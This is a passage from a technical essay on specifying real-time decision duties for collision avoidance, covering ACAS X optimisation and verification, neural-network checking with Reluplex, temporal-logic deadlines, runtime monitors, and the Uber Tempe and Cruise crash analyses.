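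ACAS X is past the research stage. Standards bodies published specifications for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018 and for the unmanned aircraft version, ACAS Xu, in 2020. But most large airliners still carry TCAS.

### Filling the table

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the design. Each state consists of the two aircraft's positions and motion, including their relative altitude, their vertical speeds and the time left until they are closest. The actions are advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not descend", or no alert.

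A near mid-air collision, meaning two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a very large penalty. Alerts carry small penalties, with extra penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb. A probabilistic model gives the chance of each possible next state, since pilots may respond late and the other aircraft may change course.

The computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest. With *k* steps left, the lowest expected cost from state *s* is

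$$J_k(s) = \min_{a}\left[\,c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J_{k-1}(s')\right]$$

Here *c* is the immediate cost of action *a*, *P* is the probability of moving to state *s′*, and *J*<sub>k−1</sub> is the cost the computer has already worked out for that state. This method is called dynamic programming.

In an example with invented numbers, altitude is divided into blocks. The penalty is 1,000 for ending in the same block as the other aircraft and 10 for each alert. Without an alert, the aircraft has an 80% chance of staying in its block and a 10% chance each of drifting up or down by one. With a climb alert, it has an 80% chance of moving up one block and a 10% chance each of staying in its block or moving up two.

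| Position | Steps left | Cost of no alert | Cost of "climb" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same altitude | 1 | 800 | 110 | Climb |
| One block above | 1 | 100 | 10 | Climb |
| Two blocks above | 1 | 0 | 10 | No alert |
| Same altitude | 2 | 90 | 29 | Climb |

The last row depends on the other three. With two steps left, staying silent has an expected cost of 0.8 × 110 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 90, because the system can still alert at the next step. (By symmetry, an aircraft one block below has the same cost as one a block above.) If an alert cost 150 instead of 10, staying silent would become better for an aircraft one block above the other with one step left, despite a 10% chance of a collision.

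The real problem has up to 10 million states, and a desktop computer solved it in about 10 minutes. In flight, the system estimates its state once a second and looks up the best advisory. Because its sensors are noisy, it averages each advisory's score over several likely states.

The table holds a score for every advisory, so an advisory's suboptimality gap is the difference between its score and the best score. An investigator with the table and the system's state estimates could determine whether the system had given the best advisory, which nobody can do for the car at the York junction.

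Some of the optimal behaviour surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the best action can be to wait a few seconds and see which one ends up higher. Waiting avoids some needless alerts and some bad ones that the system would later have to reverse.

Other behaviour resulted from mistakes in the model. In a simplified version, the system issued no alerts during the last 5 seconds before a possible collision. The model assumed that pilots always took exactly 5 seconds to respond, so it penalised a later alert but gave it no chance of preventing the collision. Real pilots sometimes respond faster, so staying silent was the wrong choice in practice even though it was optimal in the model. The actual design assigns probabilities to a wide range of response delays. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance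 System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that the system can be less safe when pilots don't respond as the model assumes.

### Fifteen months of changing the costs

The first version Holland's team evaluated reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict.

The engineers responded by changing the cost function. They raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. They also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds, because early versions required too many disruptive climbs and descents. The tuning took nine versions and 15 months.

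| Measure | First version, compared with TCAS | Ninth version, compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a near-collision | Substantially lower | 59% lower |
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many | About two-thirds fewer |
| Advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More | 28% fewer |

All nine versions, including the one that reversed ten times, were solutions to their own optimisation problems, so all of them would have met a requirement to "choose the optimal response". The engineers rejected the early versions on other grounds. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every performance measure, and experts inspected hundreds of encounters individually. In practice, then, the requirement was to match or beat an existing system, much as car regulation compares a self-driving system with a reference driver. Optimisation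 was a good way to meet this requirement, since changing a penalty and recomputing the table is much easier than rewriting the rules.

Giving a second reversal an infinite penalty bans it. This stops the system from repeatedly reversing its advice, but also rules out a second reversal when one would help. The ban may well be right for pilots under stress, but it was not a result of the optimisation.

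The model used for optimisation also did not explicitly include approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, so in the 2012 results ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS during these approaches. The developers later built a separate table for them.

The system's advice prevented most near-collisions but also caused some. In simulation, for every 10,000 near-collisions that would have happened with no system, about 148 happened with the ninth version, and its own advice caused about 81 of those. With TCAS, 360 happened, and its advice caused 162. A system that minimises expected cost can cause some collisions as long as its advice prevents many more.

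### Where the optimal advice is provably safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) investigated where the table's advice was safe. They worked with the ACAS X developers on run 13, which was then the newest version for airliners.

They began with the laws of motion and ignored the table. For advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, they assumed that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g* or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. This gives the lowest path the aircraft could follow. They surrounded the aircraft with an imaginary puck, 500 feet in radius and extending 100 feet above and below, and moved the puck along that path. An intruder that is always below or beside the puck is in the "safe region" for that advice.

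Researchers used a theorem prover called KeYmaera to prove that no near-collision can happen if the intruder starts in the safe region and the pilot follows the advice. They did the same for pilots who react late. The proof reduces all possible future paths to a formula about the present positions and speeds, and a computer can check this formula quickly.

They then checked the table's advice against the formulas at 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, at 97.7% of these points either the table's advice passed the safety check or no available advisory did. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice failed but another advisory passed.

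In one of these counterexamples, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the other is 1,200 feet above it and descending at the same rate. If both continue, they cross altitudes while still about 1,800 feet apart and have about 1,000 feet of vertical separation when they pass. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off about 6 seconds later, after climbing another 155 feet, and the other aircraft passes with less than 70 feet of vertical separation. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers began working to improve.

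Many of the other counterexamples are less worrying. The safety check assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory indefinitely, but ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. A follow-up, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), therefore defined advice as "safeable" if a later advisory can still correct it in time. Between 32 million and 899 million points failed this version of the check, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. That is at most 0.14% of the table. All the comparisons took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

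The follow-up also repeated the stricter check, but only on the roughly 196 billion points where no advisory was already in force. About 15 billion of those, or nearly 8%, failed. The 2.3% figure is therefore lower partly because it covers more of the table.

Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because ACAS X interpolates between the points of its table. An advisory can be the best choice in the middle of a table cell even if it isn't the best at any corner. The analysis also assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) object that such severe restrictions on the intruder make the guarantees less meaningful in real traffic, and they instead model the encounter as a game between the two aircraft.

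An optimal table can fail a safety check even if it was computed correctly. The table minimises an average, so it may give no alert when a collision is possible but unlikely, whereas the proof has to cover every path its assumptions allow. Jeannin and colleagues suggest having ACAS X choose the best advisory from only those in the safe regions. "Optimal" would then mean the best of the provably safe options, and the system would still need a rule for cases where there are none.

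### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu can tell an unmanned aircraft to turn left or right, so it needs a larger table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a version with seven state variables, 120 million grid points and five possible actions. It needed more than 2 GB of storage even after engineers had reduced the original table by a factor of 180. Older certified aircraft computers would need a version smaller than about 120 MB. The researchers trained a neural network of only 2.4 MB to reproduce the table's scores.

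The best and second-best actions often have similar scores, so a small error can change the advice. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised the network more heavily for underestimating the best action's score or overestimating the others. With this penalty, the network reproduced 90–94% of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72–74% under an ordinary measure of error.

In the remaining 6–10% of those cases, the network did not select the action with the best score in the table. But in simulations the compressed system did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. The table is optimal only for a simplified world made of grid points, and the researchers think the network smooths out errors between those points. The network would have failed a rule that required it to reproduce the table's optimal advice, even though it performed better.

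A later version used 45 smaller networks to speed up the calculation. According to *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each has five inputs, 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters.

Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a new solver, which they describe in *Reluplex* (2017). The solver allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent while it searches, and splits the ReLU into separate on and off cases only if repeated corrections fail. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. Reluplex solved all eight simple queries in a trial, taking 2 to 93 seconds each, while the best general-purpose solver solved three within four hours.

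The team then tested ten properties that the networks ought to have. These were much harder, as some of the results show.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well when the intruder is distant and much slower | Held for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | About 110 hours for the 41 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring action in a similar situation | Failed for 35 of 36 networks | About 23 hours |
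| The network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead (two properties) | Held for all 42 networks tested | About 8 and 3.5 hours |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Failed for the one network tested | About 11 hours |

The 35 failures were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The solver correctly showed that the property was false, but the property poorly described what the developers wanted. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic, so its results are strong evidence rather than strict proofs.

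Of the ten properties, those about an intruder straight ahead concern safety, because a missing alert there could lead to a collision. Others concern needless or inconsistent alerts. None addresses whether the advice is optimal, and none shows that an aircraft following the networks' advice from second to second will avoid a collision.

Near-optimality would be easy to check at the 120 million grid points, because a computer could run the networks at each one and use the table to find how much worse their choice is than the best one. The right answer is less clear between grid points, as the simulations showed.

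Current tools are much faster than Reluplex. The verification competition VNN-COMP allows about two minutes for each standard query on these networks, and the leading tools answer nearly all of them. Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for the 41 proofs about a distant intruder, although on older hardware. Researchers still use the 45 networks as a benchmark, for example in *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks. The published standard for ACAS Xu, however, specifies lookup tables, which take up about 5 GB.

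### Why a road is harder

ACAS Xu needs only seven variables because its table covers one intruder. With several intruders, it scores the advisories for each one separately, then either adds the scores or uses only those for the most dangerous one. This shortcut is sensible but doesn't guarantee the best response to all the intruders together. The York junction has two other road users, the truck and the motorbike. If a second intruder added four variables with 20 values each, the table would grow from 120 million points to about 19 trillion.

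Choosing an action is also simpler in the air. ACAS Xu chooses from five turning advisories and ACAS Xa from fewer than 20 vertical ones, and the sky in the advised direction is usually empty. A car can combine any amount of braking with any amount of steering, and the space beside it may contain a cyclist.

Aircraft also cooperate. When one aircraft with TCAS or ACAS Xa receives an alert about another, it sends the other a message not to climb or not to descend. If both choose incompatible manoeuvres at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number reverses its advice. A car has no such link with a pedestrian. Even in aviation, cooperation can fail. In simulations, ACAS Xu's guidance for keeping a safe distance has produced "livelock", where two unmanned aircraft keep reacting to each other and neither can get past.

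Collision avoidance in the air is also a last resort. Flight rules put eastbound and westbound aircraft at different altitudes, and air traffic controllers keep them apart, so ACAS X rarely needs to issue an alert. A car on a busy street has to deal with possible collisions continuously, often a few metres from the people it might hit.

Perhaps the largest difference from driving is that aviation has an agreed model of the danger. The developers estimated collision risk with an encounter model built from nine months of US radar data, checked it against a European model, and tested performance in ordinary operations on more than 100,000 recorded encounters. They tested ACAS X and TCAS on the same simulated traffic. Engineers who disagreed about a probability, like the two in the brake-or-swerve example, could therefore settle it by running the shared model. Carmakers and regulators have no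 comparable model of how pedestrians, cyclists and drivers behave in the seconds before a crash.

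## How can a duty to keep reassessing be specified and checked?

ACAS X looks up its advice in a table once a second, and a lookup takes about the same time in every situation. A car has no such table, so its planner has to recalculate while conditions on the road change, and the calculation may finish too late to be useful. The second half of the requirement, to keep reassessing the choice, therefore needs a deadline, as well as a definition of reassessing.

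### A deadline in temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a form of temporal logic for quantities that vary over time, such as speed or distance. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a number. Besides "not" and "and", it has one timed operator, "until". The formula

$$\varphi\;\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\;\psi$$

is true if ψ becomes true at some moment between *a* and *b* seconds from now and φ holds until then. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, derives two more operators from this one. "Eventually φ", written ◇, means "true until φ", where the first part demands nothing. "Always φ", the □ of the red-light formula, means that "not φ" never happens.

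*mstlo* (2026), which describes a monitoring tool, gives the example of a temperature that must fall below 90 degrees within 5 minutes whenever it exceeds 100. A duty to reassess has the same form:

$$\Box\,\big(\text{relevant change} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,\tau]}\,\text{new decision}\big)$$

A duty to keep reassessing can be specified as a requirement that the system make a new decision within τ seconds of any relevant change. This is precise enough for software to check, but a car can comply with it and still drive into the motorbike at the York junction.

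A planner can recalculate frequently and still miss a new hazard if it uses old data. Suppose it runs 20 times a second but always uses a picture of the junction from time zero. When a motorbike comes into view, the planner makes a new decision within 50 milliseconds, but it decides to accelerate because the motorbike isn't in the picture.

The car can also fail by repeatedly changing its plan. Suppose it accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, brakes at the same rate for half a second, and repeats. It reaches the turn after about 3.6 seconds at about 12 mph, having neither cleared the junction nor stopped. The early version of ACAS X that reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds had the same fault.

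### Closing the loopholes

To rule out decisions based on old data, the formula has to connect each decision to the change that prompted it. Let *w* be the time for which the oldest relevant change has been waiting for a plan that takes it into account. The response clause then becomes

$$\Box\,(w \le \tau)$$

For the planner with the old picture, *w* keeps growing from the moment the motorbike appears, so the car breaches the clause after τ seconds.

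A system with a frozen camera would still pass, because it receives no new pictures and so registers no changes. A second clause therefore limits the age of the newest data behind the plan, for example to 0.2 seconds. This clause should also forbid the system from discarding earlier observations of something that is still there, because one picture gives a pedestrian's position, but it takes at least two to work out which way she is walking.

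"Relevant" is harder to define. If it means any change that alters the best action, the system has to recompute the best action to find out whether a change is relevant. If it means any change in the data, camera noise counts. A workable definition could use reachable sets, so that a road user is relevant if they could get into the car's planned path before the car has passed. Someone who stands 6 metres from the path and can walk at 2 m/s is then relevant to any plan that crosses that point more than 3 seconds from now. On a busy street, nearly everyone is relevant by this definition, but the clause only requires the planner to take them into account, not to brake for them.

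Many planners recalculate at a fixed rate, so they don't need a trigger. But someone still has to decide which objects are relevant enough that each calculation must include them.

The last clause says when the car may abandon a manoeuvre *m*:

$$\Box\,\big(\text{start } m \rightarrow m\;\mathcal{U}_{[0,T]}\,(\text{done} \lor \text{unsafe} \lor J_m - J_{\text{new}} > \delta)\big)$$

The symbol ∨ means "or", *T* is the longest the manoeuvre should take, and the *J*s are the expected costs of continuing and of switching. The car must continue its manoeuvre until the manoeuvre is finished, continuing becomes unsafe, or another plan is better by more than a margin δ.

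In the brake-or-swerve example with a severe collision cost of 20, a planner whose risk estimate wavers between 4% and 6% would switch actions with every reading. The expected costs of the two actions never differ by more than 0.2, so a margin of 0.25 prevents this. The margin is less strict than ACAS X's ban on a second reversal, since a large enough benefit still justifies a change. However, the car may keep to a plan even when it calculates that another is slightly better. A duty to take the best action at every moment is therefore consistent with this clause only if it allows a tolerance of at least δ.

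### How much time the junction leaves

At the York junction, the car must begin stopping by the 3-second mark. Suppose its software recognises the motorbike at 2 seconds, a second after it came into view. That leaves 1 second to decide and act. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the software must decide within the other half-second.

A planner that works in cycles loses some of that time before it starts. If it recognises the motorbike just after a cycle has begun, the information waits a full period *p* for the next cycle, which then takes *c* seconds to compute. The condition is therefore

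$$p + c \le 0.5\ \text{s}$$

If a planner begins each calculation as soon as it finishes the last one, *p* equals *c*, so each calculation may take at most a quarter of a second.

The answer also depends on when the clock starts. If it starts at recognition, slow perception doesn't count against the manufacturer, and a car that never recognises the motorbike can't breach the clause at all. If it starts when the motorbike comes into view, the whole chain has 2 seconds, and this car uses one of them to recognise the motorbike. The second version is better for everyone else on the road. An investigator can check compliance with it from the camera recording, but the car can't check it while driving, because its software has no record of what it failed to notice.

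No single τ suits every road. If something could appear 18 metres ahead, a car that takes 1 second to start braking, and then brakes at 7 m/s², can stop in time from about 23 mph. A car that starts braking in half a second can stop in time from about 28 mph. A manufacturer with slow software could therefore meet the deadline by making its cars drive more slowly, and a regulator could let τ vary with speed and visibility.

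### The longest a calculation can take

To guarantee a decision within a quarter of a second, engineers need to know the program's worst-case execution time, which is the longest it can take on a given processor for any input and any starting condition. Testing finds only the longest time among the runs tested.

Part of the difficulty is that a program's running time can be hard to predict. A search for a good trajectory might need 5 rounds on an empty road and 50 on a crowded one, and no method can determine for every possible program whether it will ever finish. Engineers who write safety-critical software usually cap the number of rounds for this reason.

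The processor adds more uncertainty about how long a program will take to run. It keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and fetching a value from main memory instead can take a hundred times as long. Whether a value is in the cache depends on what the processor was doing earlier, including work for other programs. Several processor cores may also compete for the same memory. An analyst can assume the worst at each step, but the resulting bound may be many times longer than any observed run. A carmaker that relied on that bound would have to buy a much faster computer and leave it idle most of the time.

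The running time of a neural network is easier to predict in one respect, because a single pass through an ordinary network always needs about the same number of operations. Models that write out an answer word by word are less predictable, since longer answers take more time.

Published speeds for learned planners differ by a factor of 25. In 2023, Bo Jiang and colleagues reported 4.5 plans a second for VAD, an end-to-end driving network, and 1.8 for an earlier network, UniAD. DiffusionDrive, from late 2024, reached 45 a second on a desktop graphics card. If each network runs without pauses, a hazard that appears just after one plan has started must wait for the next. The wait and the new calculation together take up to about 1.1 seconds for UniAD, 0.44 for VAD and 0.04 for DiffusionDrive. UniAD would therefore miss the half-second limit at the junction, and VAD would barely meet it. However,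 the three ran on different hardware and the figures are averages, so checking a deadline would require the worst-case time on the car's own computer.

### Answers that improve with time

An anytime algorithm avoids part of this problem. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in 1988 for a program that can return a usable answer whenever it is interrupted, and generally a better one the longer it runs. At the junction, such a planner could start with a plan to stop, compare it with alternatives one at a time, and keep the best found so far. When the half second runs out, the car carries out the plan it has kept. Engineers have to guarantee only how soon the first plan is ready and how quickly the program responds to the interruption.

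The guarantee depends on the first plan being safe, so the car should keep a verified fallback at each replanning step. An ordinary driving network is also not an anytime algorithm, because it produces no plan if it is stopped halfway through a pass.

The usual definition of an optimal action treats calculation as free and instantaneous. Suppose one program takes 0.4 seconds to find a manoeuvre with an expected cost of 1.1, while another takes 0.9 seconds to find the best manoeuvre, with a cost of 1. If the deadline is half a second, the second program's answer is optimal and useless. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging the program instead of the action. A program is bounded optimal if no other program on the same machine would do better on average:

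$$\ell^{*} \in \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, E)$$

*L_M* is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, *E* is the environment, and *V* is the expected score, which includes the effects of delay.

This is probably the most sensible meaning of "best response in real time", because it covers both the quality of a decision and its timing. But as a legal requirement it would be even harder to check than the original, because an assessor would have to show that no other program the computer could run would drive better. A manufacturer could also lower the standard by fitting a slower computer, unless the rule set a minimum speed for the hardware.

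Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser version. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as any program on the original machine. This is useful for theory, but if the factor is ten, a plan that should take 0.2 seconds could take 2 seconds, by which time the car at the junction may have no safe option.

### Deadlines when a component may be wrong

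A decision made on time can still be wrong about whether the road is clear. *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems* (Baruah, Burns and Griffin, 2022) describes a vehicle that repeatedly checks its path for hazards, with a deadline for each check. It has several components, some of them learned, that use different sensors. If a component reports a hazard, the vehicle stops as quickly as it safely can. If a component reports a clear path, it also gives the probability that it is wrong. The vehicle runs one component after another until the combined uncertainty is low enough. If time runs out first, an emergency handler takes over and may also stop the vehicle.

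Each component has a known running time, a worst-case limit on its uncertainty and a tighter limit that it meets in typical conditions. In one example, the vehicle has 8 units of time to reduce the uncertainty to 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

| Component | Running time | Worst-case uncertainty | Typical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 2 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| C2 | 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| C3 | 4 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

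Running all three would take 9 units, which is too long. A fixed schedule has to use C2 and C3, because they are the only pair whose worst-case uncertainties multiply to 10⁻⁹. It takes 7 units every time. A flexible schedule runs C3 first. If C3 achieves its typical uncertainty of 10⁻⁶, C1 is enough to reach the target, for a total of 6 units. Otherwise the vehicle runs C2 and finishes in 7 units, which still meets the deadline.

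The saving can be much larger. Baruah and colleagues construct a case in which the fixed schedule uses all the available time, however long that is, while the flexible one typically needs 2 units. Finding the best order is NP-hard, though a modest laptop could do it for about 30 components. The vehicle can store the answer in advance as one normal sequence and a set of alternatives.

The method determines the order of the checks, but it relies on two assumptions that may not hold on the road. It assumes the running times are fixed and known, which removes the execution-time problem. It also multiplies the uncertainties, which is valid only if the components fail independently. Fog can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time. If C2 and C3 share a cause of failure that occurs once in 100,000 checks, their combined uncertainty can't fall below 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the target. The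 worst-case limits must also hold for learned components "under all circumstances", and nobody knows how to guarantee that for a network that processes camera images.

### What a monitor can check on the road

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a formula against a system's data while the system runs. It requires no proof about the network that makes the decisions, because it checks only what happens. Harper, Alam and Pipe (2021) used this kind of check for an overtaking manoeuvre both in simulation and at run time, so a manufacturer could test a clause before release and keep checking the same clause in the car.

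A monitor can report a new decision as soon as it arrives, but it can report a missed deadline only after τ seconds, which may be too late. The *mstlo* tool can give a verdict early if later data could no longer change it. It can also calculate a range for the margin by which the system meets a formula, and narrow that range as data arrive. For the response clause, the useful number is τ − *w*, the time remaining. If this falls below the time the brakes need, the car can start braking before it has breached any requirement.

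*SENTIL* (2026) describes a monitor that its developers ran inside the Apollo self-driving software in the CARLA driving simulator. The test formula required the car to stay within 0.3 metres of its lane position, keep at least 5 metres from obstacles and have a 99% probability of avoiding a collision in any 10-second window. The monitor's memory use depends on the longest time limit in the formula, not on the length of the drive, which suits a car that is on the road all day.

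A precise formula can easily be a bad one, as those numbers show. A car that crashed in 1% of its 10-second windows would crash about every 17 minutes. A car required to keep a clearance of 5 metres could not drive down a street with parked cars on both sides. None of the three conditions would detect that a car was following an out-of-date plan.

A monitor can use time stamps to check how old the data and plans are, and it can compare the scores the planner assigned before and after a change of plan. Relevance is harder to check. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, point out that monitors traditionally rely on a few state variables, such as positions and speeds, that must first be extracted from the sensor data. If the perception system misses a motorbike, the monitor's data will omit it too. Their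 method compares a network's internal summary of the current scene with its summaries of reference scenes, so it doesn't need a list of objects. Its results agreed well with the actual state in robot manipulation tasks, but those tasks are very different from driving in traffic.

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to estimate safety-related quantities from images. They use a separate set of recordings to measure how wrong the estimates tend to be, and widen the safety margins accordingly. Their formulas concern only the past, as the clause *w* ≤ τ does, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for later data. On real driving data from Waymo, the estimates stayed within the guaranteed error rate. A simpler version, which estimates only the present and builds up the history as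 it goes, became overcautious over long periods. The guarantee also holds only if new scenes resemble the recordings, which is least likely for rare hazards.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US government's transport accident investigator, found from the car's data that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph.

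| Seconds before impact | System's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
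| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For instance, it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. But each time the system changed an object's class, it ignored the earlier positions. It then had only one position and no direction of travel, so it usually treated the pedestrian as stationary. The designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

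At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds she had moved into that path, so the plan no longer worked. As its designers had specified for emergencies, the system then suppressed braking for 1 second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. The operator had been looking down, with a television programme streaming on her phone, until about a second before the impact. After that second of suppression, the system calculated that its permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

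The system would have mostly complied with a rule that merely required a new decision after each change until the last 1.2 seconds, because it was constantly revising its predictions. Its data were also fresh, but it broke the other half of the data clause by discarding what it had already observed of the woman. It also broke the response clause if relevance depends on where a person could go. She reached the car's path within 5.6 seconds of being detected, so by that test she was relevant from the start, but the system first planned for her 4.1 seconds after detecting her. By a rough calculation from the car's braking limits, it had to start braking no later than about 3.4 seconds after detecting her, or 2.2 seconds before the impact, to stop short of her.

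The suppression lasted exactly 1 second, so a τ of 1 second, borrowed from the York junction, would have allowed it. The car covered about 19 metres in that time. If it had started braking at once, it would probably have hit her at a little over 30 mph. Much of that remaining speed was due to Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up. With the higher limit that the company adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

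Uber told investigators that it had added the suppression because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. This was a real concern. Another driver had rear-ended an Uber car in 25 of the test fleet's 37 earlier incidents, although the investigators' figures don't show whether sudden braking was the cause. Uber's mistake was to rely on a human who might not be watching, and to give no alert when the suppression began.

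Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 ways the woman might have moved. Its braking system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided her in 17 of them, mainly because braking gave her time to get past. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse, but Volvo's single-purpose safety feature would probably still have done better than Uber's system, which kept reassessing the situation.

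According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and removed the suppression. The company replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new version, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

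### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation that includes a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

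The woman landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car started braking about half a second after she landed and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph by contact. Exponent calculated that the car had to request braking at the moment she landed to avoid her completely. No reassessment deadline measured from her landing could have helped. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise system had predicted paths for both her and the Nissan but did not account for a possible collision between them. Under the reachable-set definition, she was arguably relevant before she landed, though Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

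The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. Its system had lost track of where she was and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The programmed response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane, while the correct classification would have led to an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the system did not recognize the position as a place to stop. So the car set off again and reached 7.7 mph.

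The car met the wording of the original duty, since it reassessed promptly after a relevant change. It broke the data clause, because its estimate of the woman's position was wrong and it did not keep track of her, though she had been directly in front of it moments earlier. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The map error suggests that the data clause should cover maps as well as sensor readings.

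The clause on abandoning a plan might have kept the car where it was, because it would have allowed the car to move only if staying put was unsafe or moving was better by a clear margin. Pulling over was better given what the system mistakenly believed. But a system that has just lost sight of a pedestrian at the front bumper should allow for some chance that she is under the car. If moving would kill anyone underneath, and blocking the lane is as bad as a minor collision, then the threshold from the brake-or-swerve example applies, and moving is worthwhile only if the chance that she is there is below about 0.09%.

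The car had one more opportunity to reassess about 3.8 seconds after the collision, when its traction control registered an event because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement. The system began an immediate stop 2 seconds later, when one rear wheel's rotation had differed too much from the others', and the car came to rest 3 seconds after that. If the traction event counts as a relevant change, the car also violated a response clause with a τ of 1 second. A monitor that relied on the same object track as the planner would have had no basis for rejecting the pullover, but one that also used the wheel data could have raised an alarm earlier.

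Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, and Krisher (2023) reported that the updated cars would likewise stay where they are in similar cases. A car that follows this rule doesn't have to locate the pedestrian or determine whether pulling over would be better.

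## Can a vehicle be kept safe without proving its choice is the best?

A vehicle can be kept safe without proving that its choice is the best, if certain assumptions about the road hold. A learned planner can propose an action while a simpler program checks only whether that action stays within safe limits. If it doesn't, the car carries out a fallback that the program has already verified. Nobody has to prove anything about the planner, because the program checks each proposal however it was produced.

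Companies already build cars in roughly this way. Waymo, for example, has a separate onboard layer that verifies its model's trajectories. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) notes that developers often confine learning to higher-level decisions, such as the choice of manoeuvre, and use more predictable conventional methods as a safeguard underneath.

The limits have to account for what could happen next, because blocking an unsafe action at the last moment can be too late. A car that stays within the limits now must still have a safe option at the next check, a property engineers call recursive feasibility.

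### A minimum following distance

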